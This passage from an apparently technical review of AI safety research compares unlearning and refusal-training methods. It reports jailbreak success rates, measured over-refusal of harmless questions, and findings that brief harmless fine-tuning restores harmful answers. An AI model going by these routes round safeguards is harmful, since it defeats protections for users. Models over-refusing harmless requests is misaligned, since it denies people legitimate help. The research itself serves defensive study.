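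Sasaki and colleagues avoid having to list harms by making a model forget everything outside one subject, in this case medicine. They have the model write varied text, then train it to treat every possible next token in such text as equally likely, while also training it on medical questions and answers. Whenever the trained model's output is close to random, a program replaces it with a fixed refusal. Jailbreaks succeeded on at most 0.3% of attempts, and the model's medical ability was about the same as after ordinary medical training.

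But the largest model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 71% to less than 1%. That loss might be acceptable for a hospital's appointment assistant, but not for a general chatbot. The approach is an extreme form of over-refusal, because the model is meant to decline nearly every harmless request outside medicine.

### Harms without a fixed answer

The argument that relies on harmful answers being similar is weakest for open-ended requests, whose harmful answers have little in common. When automated rewriting of a request still succeeded after unlearning, the request was often open-ended, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy.

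To look for further weaknesses in the Llama model trained with Safe Unlearning, Zhang, Yang and colleagues attacked it with 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies that covers 16 categories of risk. Most of the failures involving discrimination, harm to children, and hate or toxicity were subtle. For example, sorting people's profiles by nationality requires no dangerous knowledge, but the result can be discriminatory. Such a request has no particular harmful answer to put in a forget set.

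In other failures, whether the answer was harmful depended on context or policy. A farmer and a poisoner might both want instructions for building a chemical sprayer. One company may allow a dating script for young adults that another forbids. If the same answer is acceptable in one case and harmful in the other, the model can distinguish the cases only by the request, which a jailbreak disguises.

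Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested how well unlearning separates such cases. They collected 2,583 pairs of answers covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Each pair contains a harmful use of a concept and a harmless one of similar length and detail. They fine-tuned four models on both halves, then used four unlearning methods to make the models forget the harmful half. Their main measure was

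contextual separation = helpfulness on harmless requests − harmfulness on harmful requests

The unlearned models scored well below comparison models trained only on the harmless half. How well unlearning separated harmful from harmless uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method. On Qwen2.5-3B, gradient ascent cut word overlap with the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, but also cut overlap with the harmless ones from 0.70 to 0.09.

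Word overlap is a harsh test of helpfulness, since a good answer can use different words. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen scored only 0.18 on the harmless answers. Still, gradient ascent cut both scores by a similar amount, even though the harmless half served as its retain set.

### What the protection cost

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" The table shows the share each version refused.

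| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Refusal training | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Direct preference optimization, large β | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| Direct preference optimization, small β | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| RMU | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6% | 7.2% |

Safe Unlearning raised the number of harmless questions that Llama refused from 10 to 74. Circuit breakers raised it only to 13, and automated rewriting attacks succeeded less often against them, so a developer would have gained nothing from accepting the extra refusals on this model. On Mistral, however, Safe Unlearning caused fewer refusals than circuit breakers did, so neither method always causes fewer.

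Llama's refusal rate reached 29.6% when training on example refusals also made harmful answers less likely. Refusal training used the same examples and reached only 4.4%, so the examples can't account for the increase by themselves. Direct preference optimization shows the same pattern, with both models refusing many more requests when β was small.

Yet both models still answered 97–99% of the harmless questions about related knowledge. The extra refusals on XSTest are probably due to its wording, since its questions use words like "kill" or "explode" in a harmless sense, whereas the related-knowledge questions were plain ones, such as how cash machines work.

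A chatbot can refuse a much larger share of XSTest questions than of everyday requests. Suppose that one request in 200 resembles an XSTest question. A model that refuses 29.6% of those would wrongly refuse about 0.15% of all requests. In Zou and colleagues' tests on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, no version of their models had an over-refusal rate above 6.2%. Wrong refusals affect some users more than others, though. A nurse who asks about overdoses, for example, will meet them far more often than someone who asks for recipes.

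### Safety, over-refusal and usefulness

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, argue that unlearning faces a conflict between safety, answering harmless requests and general usefulness. In their experiments, the methods that made a model safer made it worse at the other two. Their benchmark, MUBench, combines 18 datasets: four of harmful requests, two of harmless requests that sound harmful, and twelve that test general abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. They also used ten kinds of jailbreak.

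MUBench counts a reply as safe only if it is a meaningful refusal, whereas earlier studies often accepted blank or nonsensical replies. The researchers applied seven unlearning methods to three chatbots, using a forget set of 1,400 harmful examples, and stopped each training run before the model started producing nonsense. Three people judged the replies to the harmless requests. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ethos and SKU are more selective versions of the method that subtracts weight differences.

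| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded (average) | XSTest questions refused | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 53.3% | 8.0% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1.3% | 98.7% | 2.65 |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 12.5% | 99.7% | 3.55 |
| Ethos | 22.1% | 57.2% | 4.27 |
| Plain subtraction | 25.6% | 46.0% | 4.17 |
| Negative preference optimization | 39.3% | 54.8% | 4.07 |
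| SKU | 52.3% | 8.9% | 5.25 |
| RMU | 52.6% | 8.0% | 5.06 |

Gradient ascent stopped almost every jailbreak, but the model also refused nearly every harmless question that sounded harmful. It had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its conversation score on MT-Bench fell by almost half, while its average score on the other ability tests, most of them multiple-choice, fell only from 51.3 to 47.9.

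RMU and SKU avoided increasing refusals of harmless requests only because they had almost no effect. RMU had worked well on Llama-3.1 in the Tsinghua experiment, so its settings may explain its failure here. The other methods also varied in how many harmless requests they refused for each jailbreak they stopped. Negative preference optimization, for example, caused more of these refusals than plain subtraction but stopped fewer jailbreaks.

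The models learned to refuse more requests even though the training data included no examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues examined the hidden states of Llama 2 to find out why. After gradient ascent, the hidden states for harmful requests had moved towards the region that the original model used for requests it refused, and those for the harmless XSTest questions had moved the same way. The training had apparently suppressed harmful answers by strengthening an existing refusal mechanism, which explains how the safety gain and the unwanted refusals could have the same cause.

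If so, unlearning should help less in a model whose refusal mechanism is weak. Of the three chatbots, only Llama 2 had gone through preference training, and most methods did work better on it. On Mistral, gradient ascent reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks only from 87.0% to 81.7%. The one clear exception was Ethos on Vicuna, which reduced the rate from 87.4% to 29.7%, while refusals on XSTest rose from zero to 34.8%.

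MUBench found a conflict between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests in the seven methods it tested, but this does not show that the conflict is unavoidable. The retain set for most of the methods was TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy that gives a model little practice with harmless questions that sound harmful. The seven methods also did not include circuit breakers or Safe Unlearning.

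### Drawing a sharper boundary

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to resist jailbreaks that develop over several turns of a conversation while refusing fewer harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of one such attack from 58.5% to 16.5% but raised refusals on XSTest from 6.8% to 23.6%.

The researchers mapped the hidden states and found that some good answers to borderline questions, such as how methamphetamine harms the body, were mixed in with harmful answers. Training that disrupted the harmful answers disrupted these too. X-Boundary therefore keeps the two terms of the circuit-breaker loss, includes borderline questions in the retain set and adds a third term:

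L(separate) = max(0, cosine similarity of h(refusal) and h₀(borderline))

Here h(refusal) is the current model's hidden state for a refusal of a harmful request, and h₀(borderline) is the original model's hidden state for a good answer to a borderline question. Minimising this term pushes the two vectors towards right angles. Because the circuit-breaker terms tend to move the hidden states of harmful answers towards those of refusals, they should also end up far from those of borderline answers.

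With the new term, the attack's success rate stayed at 16.5%, while refusals on XSTest fell to 8.4%. Much of the over-refusal had therefore come from poor separation of harmful and harmless requests. On PHTest, another set of harmless requests, the model still refused 28.7%, compared with 13.7% before any of this training. The new term also requires developers to know in advance which kinds of harmless question the model is likely to refuse.

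### Training on the model's own failures

Adaptive attack programs and human testers have had much more success against unlearned models than the first papers reported. One response is to let the attacks change during training as well. Jailbreak Path Unlearning does this by training a model on the jailbreaks that still work against it. Wang, Jian and colleagues published the method in *JPU* at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

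They first examined a model trained with Eraser to see why some jailbreaks still succeeded. In the middle layers, the weights that mattered for successful jailbreaks overlapped very little with those that mattered for plainly worded harmful requests, but in the later layers the two sets converged. This partly supports the argument from similar answers, because different prompts led to similar processing there. But unlearning based on plain requests had blocked only the route that those requests took through the middle layers.

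Their training program starts with a pool of about 200 jailbreak prompts. It repeatedly tries a sample of them on the current model, keeps those for which a standard refusal is still too unlikely, and adds altered copies of the ones it keeps.

The program then looks for the weights that carry these prompts towards a harmful answer. It works backwards from the probability of a word that typically opens a compliant reply, and gives each connection in the feed-forward layers a score:

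score = |weight| · |activation × gradient|

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the activation would affect that opening word. The program subtracts the same score for ordinary text, then selects the small share of connections with the highest remaining scores. These connections matter for the jailbreak but not much for normal use.

In the last step, the program updates the model to lower a loss with three terms:

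loss = L(refuse) + β · L(safe) + λ · L(keep)

L(refuse) trains the model to decline the jailbreak prompts, L(safe) moves its hidden states towards those typical of safe replies, and L(keep) is the ordinary training loss on harmless text. The first two terms change only the selected connections. The cycle then repeats with prompts that jailbreak the updated model.

Despite the method's name, no term in this loss directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer. The method is closer to refusal training with a constantly changing set of difficult requests. The model must therefore still recognise each new disguise for a harmful request, the task that the argument from similar answers was meant to avoid.

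Wang and colleagues tested it with about 70,000 jailbreak prompts, made by applying six attack methods to 50 harmful requests.

| Training | Llama-2-7B, jailbreaks that succeeded | Llama-2-7B, XSTest refused | Llama-3-8B, jailbreaks that succeeded | Llama-3-8B, XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 28.8% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.5% | 27.8% | 15.7% | 5.4% |
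| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 29.8% | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| Jailbreak Path Unlearning | 4.4% | 22.4% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

Jailbreak Path Unlearning had the lowest rate in every column, and both models refused fewer harmless questions than before unlearning. Safety improved greatly on Llama 2 but modestly on Llama 3.

The new method had an advantage in this comparison, however, because its training pool drew on five of the six attack methods in the test, and the harmful requests came from the same set of 50. The sixth method supplied less than 2% of the test's attack prompts. Safe Unlearning, by contrast, was designed to work without jailbreak prompts in training.

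A fairer comparison uses an automated attack that was not in the pool, on a different set of harmful requests. Jailbreak Path Unlearning let through 11.6% of these attempts on Llama 2, compared with 13.7% for Safe Unlearning. On Llama 3 it did slightly worse, at 11.2% compared with 10.8%. Training on changing attacks seems to help in itself, since a version with a fixed pool stopped fewer jailbreaks. But most of the advantage in the main test may come from training on the kinds of attack used there.

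Safe Unlearning looks far weaker here than in the Tsinghua experiment. It lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 by less than one percentage point, compared with a drop from 80% to 15% on Llama 3.1 at Tsinghua. The two experiments used different attacks and different starting points. Wang and colleagues began with the published model, while the Tsinghua comparison version had first been trained on ordinary conversations. That training may have weakened the model's refusals, so some of the improvement measured at Tsinghua may have come from restoring them.

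Over-refusal rates are also hard to compare across studies. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 28.8% of XSTest's questions according to Wang and colleagues, but only 8.0% according to Zhao and colleagues, who counted only complete refusals. After training with circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B refused 5.6% in one study and 23.6% in Lu, Liu and colleagues' study, which used different training data. Developers therefore can't rely on published rates and have to measure over-refusal on the model that customers will use.

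## Why the behaviour can return after further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model can bring back behaviour that its developer thought was gone. How easily the behaviour returns depends on whether the safety training destroyed the parts of the network that produce it or only made them less active.

### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic text in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers. They concentrated on the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a sum of stored vectors v, each multiplied by an activation m. The activation depends on a second stored vector, k:

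m = f(k · x)

Here x is the current hidden state, and f is close to zero unless its input is positive. Each v therefore contributes strongly only when x points in roughly the same direction as its k.

The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Some of these vectors promote obscenities, and others promote words for stupidity or cowardice. Subtracting just one of them from the hidden state at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

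They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, and it predicted Wikipedia text only slightly worse than before. Yet the weights hardly changed. Each set, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

The training had mainly changed the hidden states. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent offset that moved x away from the k's of the toxic vectors and so lowered their activations. To check this, the researchers made seven of the toxic vectors easier to activate and changed nothing else in the trained model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before the training, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as it had before the change. The model had received no new toxic text, so the ability to write it must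 still have been in the weights.

This explanation turned out to be incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) examined four models. In each original model, the researchers set the activations of the 256 most toxic vectors to their values after preference training and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

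Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the feed-forward vectors. After training, between 52% and 58% of them pushed the hidden state less in the toxic direction, while the rest pushed it more. The drop in toxicity was the difference between these two large, opposing effects. This fits a finding by Atil and colleagues, whose toxicity probe at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B drew on many dimensions of the hidden state rather than a few.

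In both studies, preference training left the weights almost unchanged. The correction makes removal look harder, though, because there is no short list of toxic vectors to delete. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small because the training penalizes departures from the original model. A smaller β weakens that penalty, so the two results might not apply to a model trained with a smaller β.

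### What hidden states still contain after unlearning

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, ask whether unlearning leaves something similar behind. They start from the model's last step, which uses the formula W · h + b to turn the hidden state h into token scores. If moving h in some direction raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A model could therefore encode a fact along that direction without showing it in its output.

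They turn this into two limits on information, measured by how much it reduces uncertainty about the fact:

information in the hidden state ≥ ½ · log(1 + N/τ²)

information in the next token ≤ ε² · V

N and V are two measures of how much the hidden state's average position along the direction varies with the fact, and τ² is the amount of random variation along it. ε measures how unevenly the token scores respond to movement in that direction. If training makes ε zero, the next token carries no information about the fact, but the first limit does not change. This proves that the hidden state can still contain information about the fact when the output doesn't, but it doesn't prove that any real unlearning method has this effect.

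To find out, the researchers trained a decoder for each layer of several unlearned models. Each decoder replaces the model's last step and turns that layer's hidden states directly into words. The researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. They used TOFU's invented authors, the MUSE-News collection of news articles, and WMDP's hazardous biology questions, rewritten so that the model had to answer in its own words.

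Several unlearned models reproduced almost none of the news articles in their output, but decoders at many layers still recovered a significant amount of the text. When asked for the year of a party mentioned in the news, a model that had unlearned the articles through negative preference optimization (NPO) answered 2004, but the decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. The pattern was the same for biology. Li, Pan and colleagues had found that simple classifiers recovered little from RMU's hidden states, but decoders that could write whole answers recovered much more.

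These decoders may overstate what the models retained, because a decoder trained on most of the forget set learns roughly what the answers look like and can guess. Training the same decoders on a model that was never trained on the material would check for this, but the main comparison is with the model before unlearning. Guessing is less of a problem for passages from news articles than for single facts. None of the three tests involved toxic text.

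### Why harmless training can undo the change

A customer's fine-tuning normally rewards good answers to the customer's own questions, and no term in the loss preserves the refusals or the offset that keeps toxicity down. This doesn't explain why harmless training would damage them, since a model has billions of weights and one might expect training on an unrelated task to miss the few combinations that matter for safety.

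Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, first show why that expectation seems reasonable. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

loss of safety ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F is a matrix, known as the Fisher information matrix, that measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the model's answers to safety-related prompts. They assume that only a small number d of directions have a large effect. If Δ pointed in a random direction among n weights, only about d/n of its squared length would lie in those sensitive directions, which is next to nothing in a large model.

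But training doesn't move in a straight line. The gradient changes as the weights change, and it can bend the path towards the sensitive directions even if the first steps avoid them. The mathematics resembles that of a car accelerating steadily from rest, whose distance grows with the square of the time. For training time t, they prove that early in training

distance moved in the sensitive directions ≥ constant · γ · t²

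loss of safety ≥ constant · λ · γ² · t⁴

where γ is the strength of the bending and λ is the sensitivity of the affected directions. Doubling the training time multiplies the minimum loss by sixteen, which would explain why safety can seem stable and then fail suddenly. The proof assumes that the bending occurs and that the model starts out perfectly trained for the safe behaviour. It also measures the loss in the probabilities of safe answers, so it can't predict how soon a particular chatbot will start answering harmful requests.

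Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the damage in two chat models. They started with each model as published and with versions given extra refusal training on 256 or 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every version on harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public data set. In some runs they trained all the weights, and in others only an adapter, a small set of added weights that commercial services typically train. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

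| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as published | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as published | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
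| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on a hundred harmless examples was enough to make every version answer most harmful requests. The extra refusal training gave a perfect score before this fine-tuning but little lasting protection, and the versions trained on 256 extra examples ended up worse than the published models. Fine-tuning with adapters did far less damage at first, but the damage grew with the amount of data.

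Training all the weights also reduced Llama's general ability. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to guessing, after 5,000. Qwen is a clearer case of harmful behaviour returning, because training on 100 examples lowered the published model's exam score by less than five points but raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.3% to 63.6%.

The researchers also chose 100 examples whose gradients conflicted as little as possible with safety. Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests after training on them. A service that screened out only the most conflicting examples would therefore have prevented some of the damage but not most of it.

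Guo and colleagues read the hidden states at each layer as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned network, the signal for refusal still grew towards the end, but the signal for compliance grew larger. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's last hidden state with the one from the model before fine-tuning, which restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the failure. But a model computes its next token almost entirely from the last hidden state, so this swap would have worked wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

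Their recovery experiments are more convincing. After the 100-example training, training on only ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. For the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, making the reply start with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training. These results suggest that the ability to refuse had survived, much as the toxic vectors survived preference training. They aren't conclusive, because a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn to from ten examples, or continue an apology it was given.

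### How much the damage varies

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how far such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. They used versions of both collections without safety-related questions and took 14,624 examples from each.

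The researchers repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, giving 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests, ten from each of 44 categories, and an automatic judge classified whether each reply gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that received substantial help.

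Harmfulness rose in every combination of model and data set. Further passes through the data either raised it more or left it at the higher level. After four passes on Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their random seed scored 0.73 and 0.82, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. A developer who compared two defences using one training run each could easily mistake a gap of that size for evidence that one works better. Adding randomness to the replies also raised Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

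Training Llama on its own answers did much less damage. After one pass through the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than at the start, and by the end it was only slightly more harmful. The questions and training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. Fraser and colleagues attribute it to how new the content or format is to the model. This fits how training works, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them produces only small updates.

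The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but it links to base models, which have had no chat training. If the researchers used those, part of the rise in harmfulness may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind. Training a base model on its own answers would teach it little about following instructions. The broader finding doesn't depend on this study, since Guo and colleagues started from chat models that refused nearly every harmful request.

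Because a reply can comply with a request for hate speech without being very toxic, Fraser and colleagues also scored the toxicity of the compliant replies using Perspective API. After training on Dolly, Mistral's compliant replies were more toxic on average, and their toxicity varied more. Llama complied more often, but the average toxicity of its compliant replies hardly changed. When the researchers asked one fine-tuned Llama model twice to write something cruel about Asian students, its first reply criticised them for xenophobia and its second contained xenophobic abuse.

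They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, but on average it then complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original model did. The service's log showed that OpenAI had checked the model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

However, when GPT-4o mini did comply, some of its replies were more toxic than before. One version threatened to kill someone for voting and, in another reply, made a crude sexual insult. The researchers saw nothing like this from the original model. The sample is small, because they scored toxicity on only 50 requests and the model refused many of them. It still shows how a fine-tuned model can refuse more often but produce worse toxic completions when it doesn't refuse.

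### Does similar data do more damage?

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that fine-tuning weakens refusals more easily when the examples used to teach them resemble the customer's fine-tuning data. They trained versions of a Llama 2 base model to follow instructions and handle harmful requests safely. For the safety training, they used either the 5,000 examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of a later task, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 chosen at random. They then fine-tuned each version on the later task.

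Similarity made some difference, but most of the increase in harmful replies happened either way. After training on Alpaca, the 7-billion-weight model went from 7.0% harmful replies to 44.7% with similar safety data, and from 6.7% to 39.7% with dissimilar data.

When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights to summarise chats, its harmfulness reached 80.3% with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. This gap of 10.3 percentage points was one of the largest on harmless data. But models with similar safety data were already about six points more harmful on average before the fine-tuning, so similarity may account for only about four points of the gap. In a few other comparisons, random or dissimilar data gave worse results.

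The study also tested a model that had received no safety examples. After the same Alpaca training, 55.3% of replies from the 7-billion-weight version of that model were harmful. The rate was still 11 to 16 percentage points lower for the models with 5,000 safety examples, so the fine-tuning had badly weakened their safety training but had not removed it.

Fraser and colleagues attribute the behaviour's return to customer data whose answers differ from what the model would have written, while Hsiung and colleagues attribute it to customer data that resembles the earlier safety examples. The two explanations are compatible because the same data set can have both properties.

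*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested gradient ascent, NPO and a third unlearning method, and found that forgotten facts returned mainly after training on sentences with a structure similar to the forgotten material. Sharing its topic mattered less. A customer's fine-tuning file could therefore bring back unlearned material even if the file contains nothing about the forbidden subject, and a check that looks only for forbidden topics would miss such a file.

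Training adapters recovered the forgotten facts faster than training all the weights, whereas Guo and colleagues found that adapters damaged refusals less. The two experiments measured different things with different data, but a provider can't assume that adapter training always does less damage.

### Relearning compared with learning from nothing

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples restored most of the abilities that a model had supposedly unlearned. Unrelated examples can't have taught the model those abilities, so the weights must have kept the means to produce them, and the unlearning had only suppressed them. Someone who can fine-tune the model can therefore undo such unlearning much as they can undo refusal training.

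The conclusion is less certain when the fine-tuning examples come from the forget set. A defender of the method can reply that any capable model learns from examples, and that a model with no trace of the behaviour would eventually acquire it too. Relearning proves that removal was incomplete only if it is faster than learning from nothing. The relevant number is

ratio = training needed by the unlearned model / training needed by a model that never learned the behaviour

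A ratio near 1 would suggest that the behaviour was removed, while a ratio far below 1 would mean that much of it had survived. The two models need to be similar in size and general ability. A damaged model may be slow to learn anything, so the tester should also check that both models learn some harmless new skill equally quickly.

When a model reproduces unlearned text after further fine-tuning, it may have learned some of that text again from the fine-tuning data, as results from Reisizadeh and colleagues show. Before unlearning, their model scored 56.3 for reproducing the news articles in the forget set. NPO cut the score to 0.3, and brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. After the same fine-tuning, a model that had unlearned the articles through SimNPO rose from 13.9 to 78.9. Because this is far above the original score, at least some of the increase must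 be new learning. Some of the 41.5 after NPO may be new learning too, but measuring how much would require a comparison with a model that was never trained on the articles.

Lee, Foote and colleagues did include such a model. Besides their experiment with Korean, they trained one small model on all four arithmetic operations and another only on addition and subtraction. They again made the first imitate the second, then trained both on multiplication and division. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of each update, and compared each model's fastest progress. The model originally trained on all four operations relearned multiplication and division much faster than the other model learned them.

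They also compared models unlearned with three ordinary methods, including gradient ascent with a retain term and RMU, with models trained on filtered data. The unlearned models again relearned the behaviour faster than the filtered models learned it. This is the most direct evidence that current methods leave the behaviour recoverable, although the models were small. Making the same comparison for a commercial chatbot would be extremely expensive, because it requires training a second model from scratch on filtered data.

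*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether fine-tuning brings back facts that were missing from the fine-tuning data and that nobody could guess from it. New learning can't explain the return of such facts, so the test needs no second model to rule it out. Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning on unrelated examples has the same advantage. Lee, Bai and colleagues brought GPT-2's toxicity back without any training.

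In some tests, researchers teach a model facts through fine-tuning, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, and then make it forget them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that these tests can overstate how robust unlearning is for what a model learned in pretraining, which includes most toxic language.

None of these studies measures the ratio for toxic language, and even a high ratio might not reassure a provider, since insults are easy to teach. Suppose a model with no history of abuse needed 20 examples to become abusive and the unlearned model needed 18. The ratio would be 0.9, close to complete removal, but a customer could still bring the abuse back with 18 examples.

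## Training meant to make the removal last

The loss in ordinary unlearning depends only on the model's behaviour at the current training step, so it does not favour weights from which the removed behaviour would be hard to recover. Developers have tried to make the removal last by simulating its reversal during training, erasing internal features, training a new network to imitate an unlearned model, and keeping the unwanted material out of the training data. Providers that run their customers' fine-tuning can also protect the model's refusals during that training or restore them afterwards.

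### Rehearsing the reversal

Tamper-resistant training, which researchers developed in 2024 for open-weight models, puts the attacker inside the training loop. At each step, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how much of the behaviour has come back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In outline, the loss is

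loss = L(forget, after the simulated attack) + λ · L(retain, before it)

where λ sets the balance. Each update is expensive because it contains a short fine-tuning run of its own. A real attacker can also train for longer than the simulated one, or with different settings.

Latent adversarial training, also from 2024, replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a disturbance δ to the model's hidden states h. The program looks for the δ, up to a maximum size ε, that best brings the unwanted behaviour back, and then trains the weights to behave well in spite of it:

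minimise, over the weights, the largest L(h + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is much cheaper than simulating fine-tuning. However, a model that withstands disturbed hidden states won't necessarily withstand changed weights.

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (2026), apply a similar idea to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They attach adjustable multipliers to the heads' outputs, train only those multipliers on the forget set, and select the heads whose multipliers change most. Training then alternates between updating the weights with RMU's loss and, with the weights fixed, training a disturbance at the selected heads that makes the model predict the forget set as it did before unlearning. This is meant to make the unlearning robust to such disturbances, but the paper describes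 the weight updates as not involving them, so it is unclear how the training produces that robustness.

Tian and Zhou tested the method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biology questions, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on documents from the forget set. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. The original model scored 64.6%, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | 10 documents | 20 documents | 50 documents |
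|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Direct preference optimization | 28.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Negative preference optimization | 30.0% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 29.1% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Tian and Zhou's method | 29.9% | 33.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

After fine-tuning on ten documents, the model unlearned with the new method had regained about a tenth of the score it had lost, compared with more than half for the RMU model. After fifty documents, it had regained about four-fifths. The new method had no advantage over RMU when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Both models still scored about 32% after fine-tuning on 500 samples of Wikipedia text, while the model unlearned with negative preference optimization had returned to 60%.

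The slower relearning doesn't seem to depend on the choice of heads. When Tian and Zhou disturbed every head in the layer, the knowledge returned slightly more slowly, although more of it was left at the start. They also used milder attack data than Łucki and colleagues, who had broken RMU more easily with text derived from exam questions. Tian and Zhou attribute RMU's better results in their experiment to this difference, but they didn't test their method on the more effective data. They also don't report the method's effect on general ability.

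Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, don't simulate an attack. They try to block a shortcut that they think makes unlearning fragile, in which gradient ascent leaves alone the weights that promote a harmful answer and turns inactive weights into suppressors. Later fine-tuning can easily disable these suppressors. Their method first estimates what each weight contributes to the harmful answer:

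contribution = weight × gradient of log p(harmful answer)

A positive contribution means that the weight promotes the answer. The method then scales down the gradient ascent step for each weight:

update = ascent step / [(1 + α · f) · (1 + β · h)]

Here f measures how much the weight matters for ordinary text, and h is 0 if the weight promotes the harmful answer and 1 if it doesn't. The researchers set β to 20, so a weight that doesn't promote the harmful answer changes only 1/21 as much as it otherwise would. Most of the unlearning therefore has to come from weights that promote the harmful answer.

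After this training, Llama-3-8B refused 93.9% of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and it refused 91.7% after the researchers fine-tuned it again. With gradient ascent, the rate fell from 86.9% to 78.6%. Removing the limit on suppressors made little difference to Qwen2.5-3B at first, but after further fine-tuning its refusal rate was 81.2% instead of 88.6%, which supports the researchers' explanation. But an earlier method called CIR, which removes from each update the components that harmful and ordinary text share, did about as well without the limit. After the further fine-tuning, its refusal rate was 91.5% on Llama and 89.5% on Qwen2.5-3B, slightly above the 88.6% achieved with the limit.

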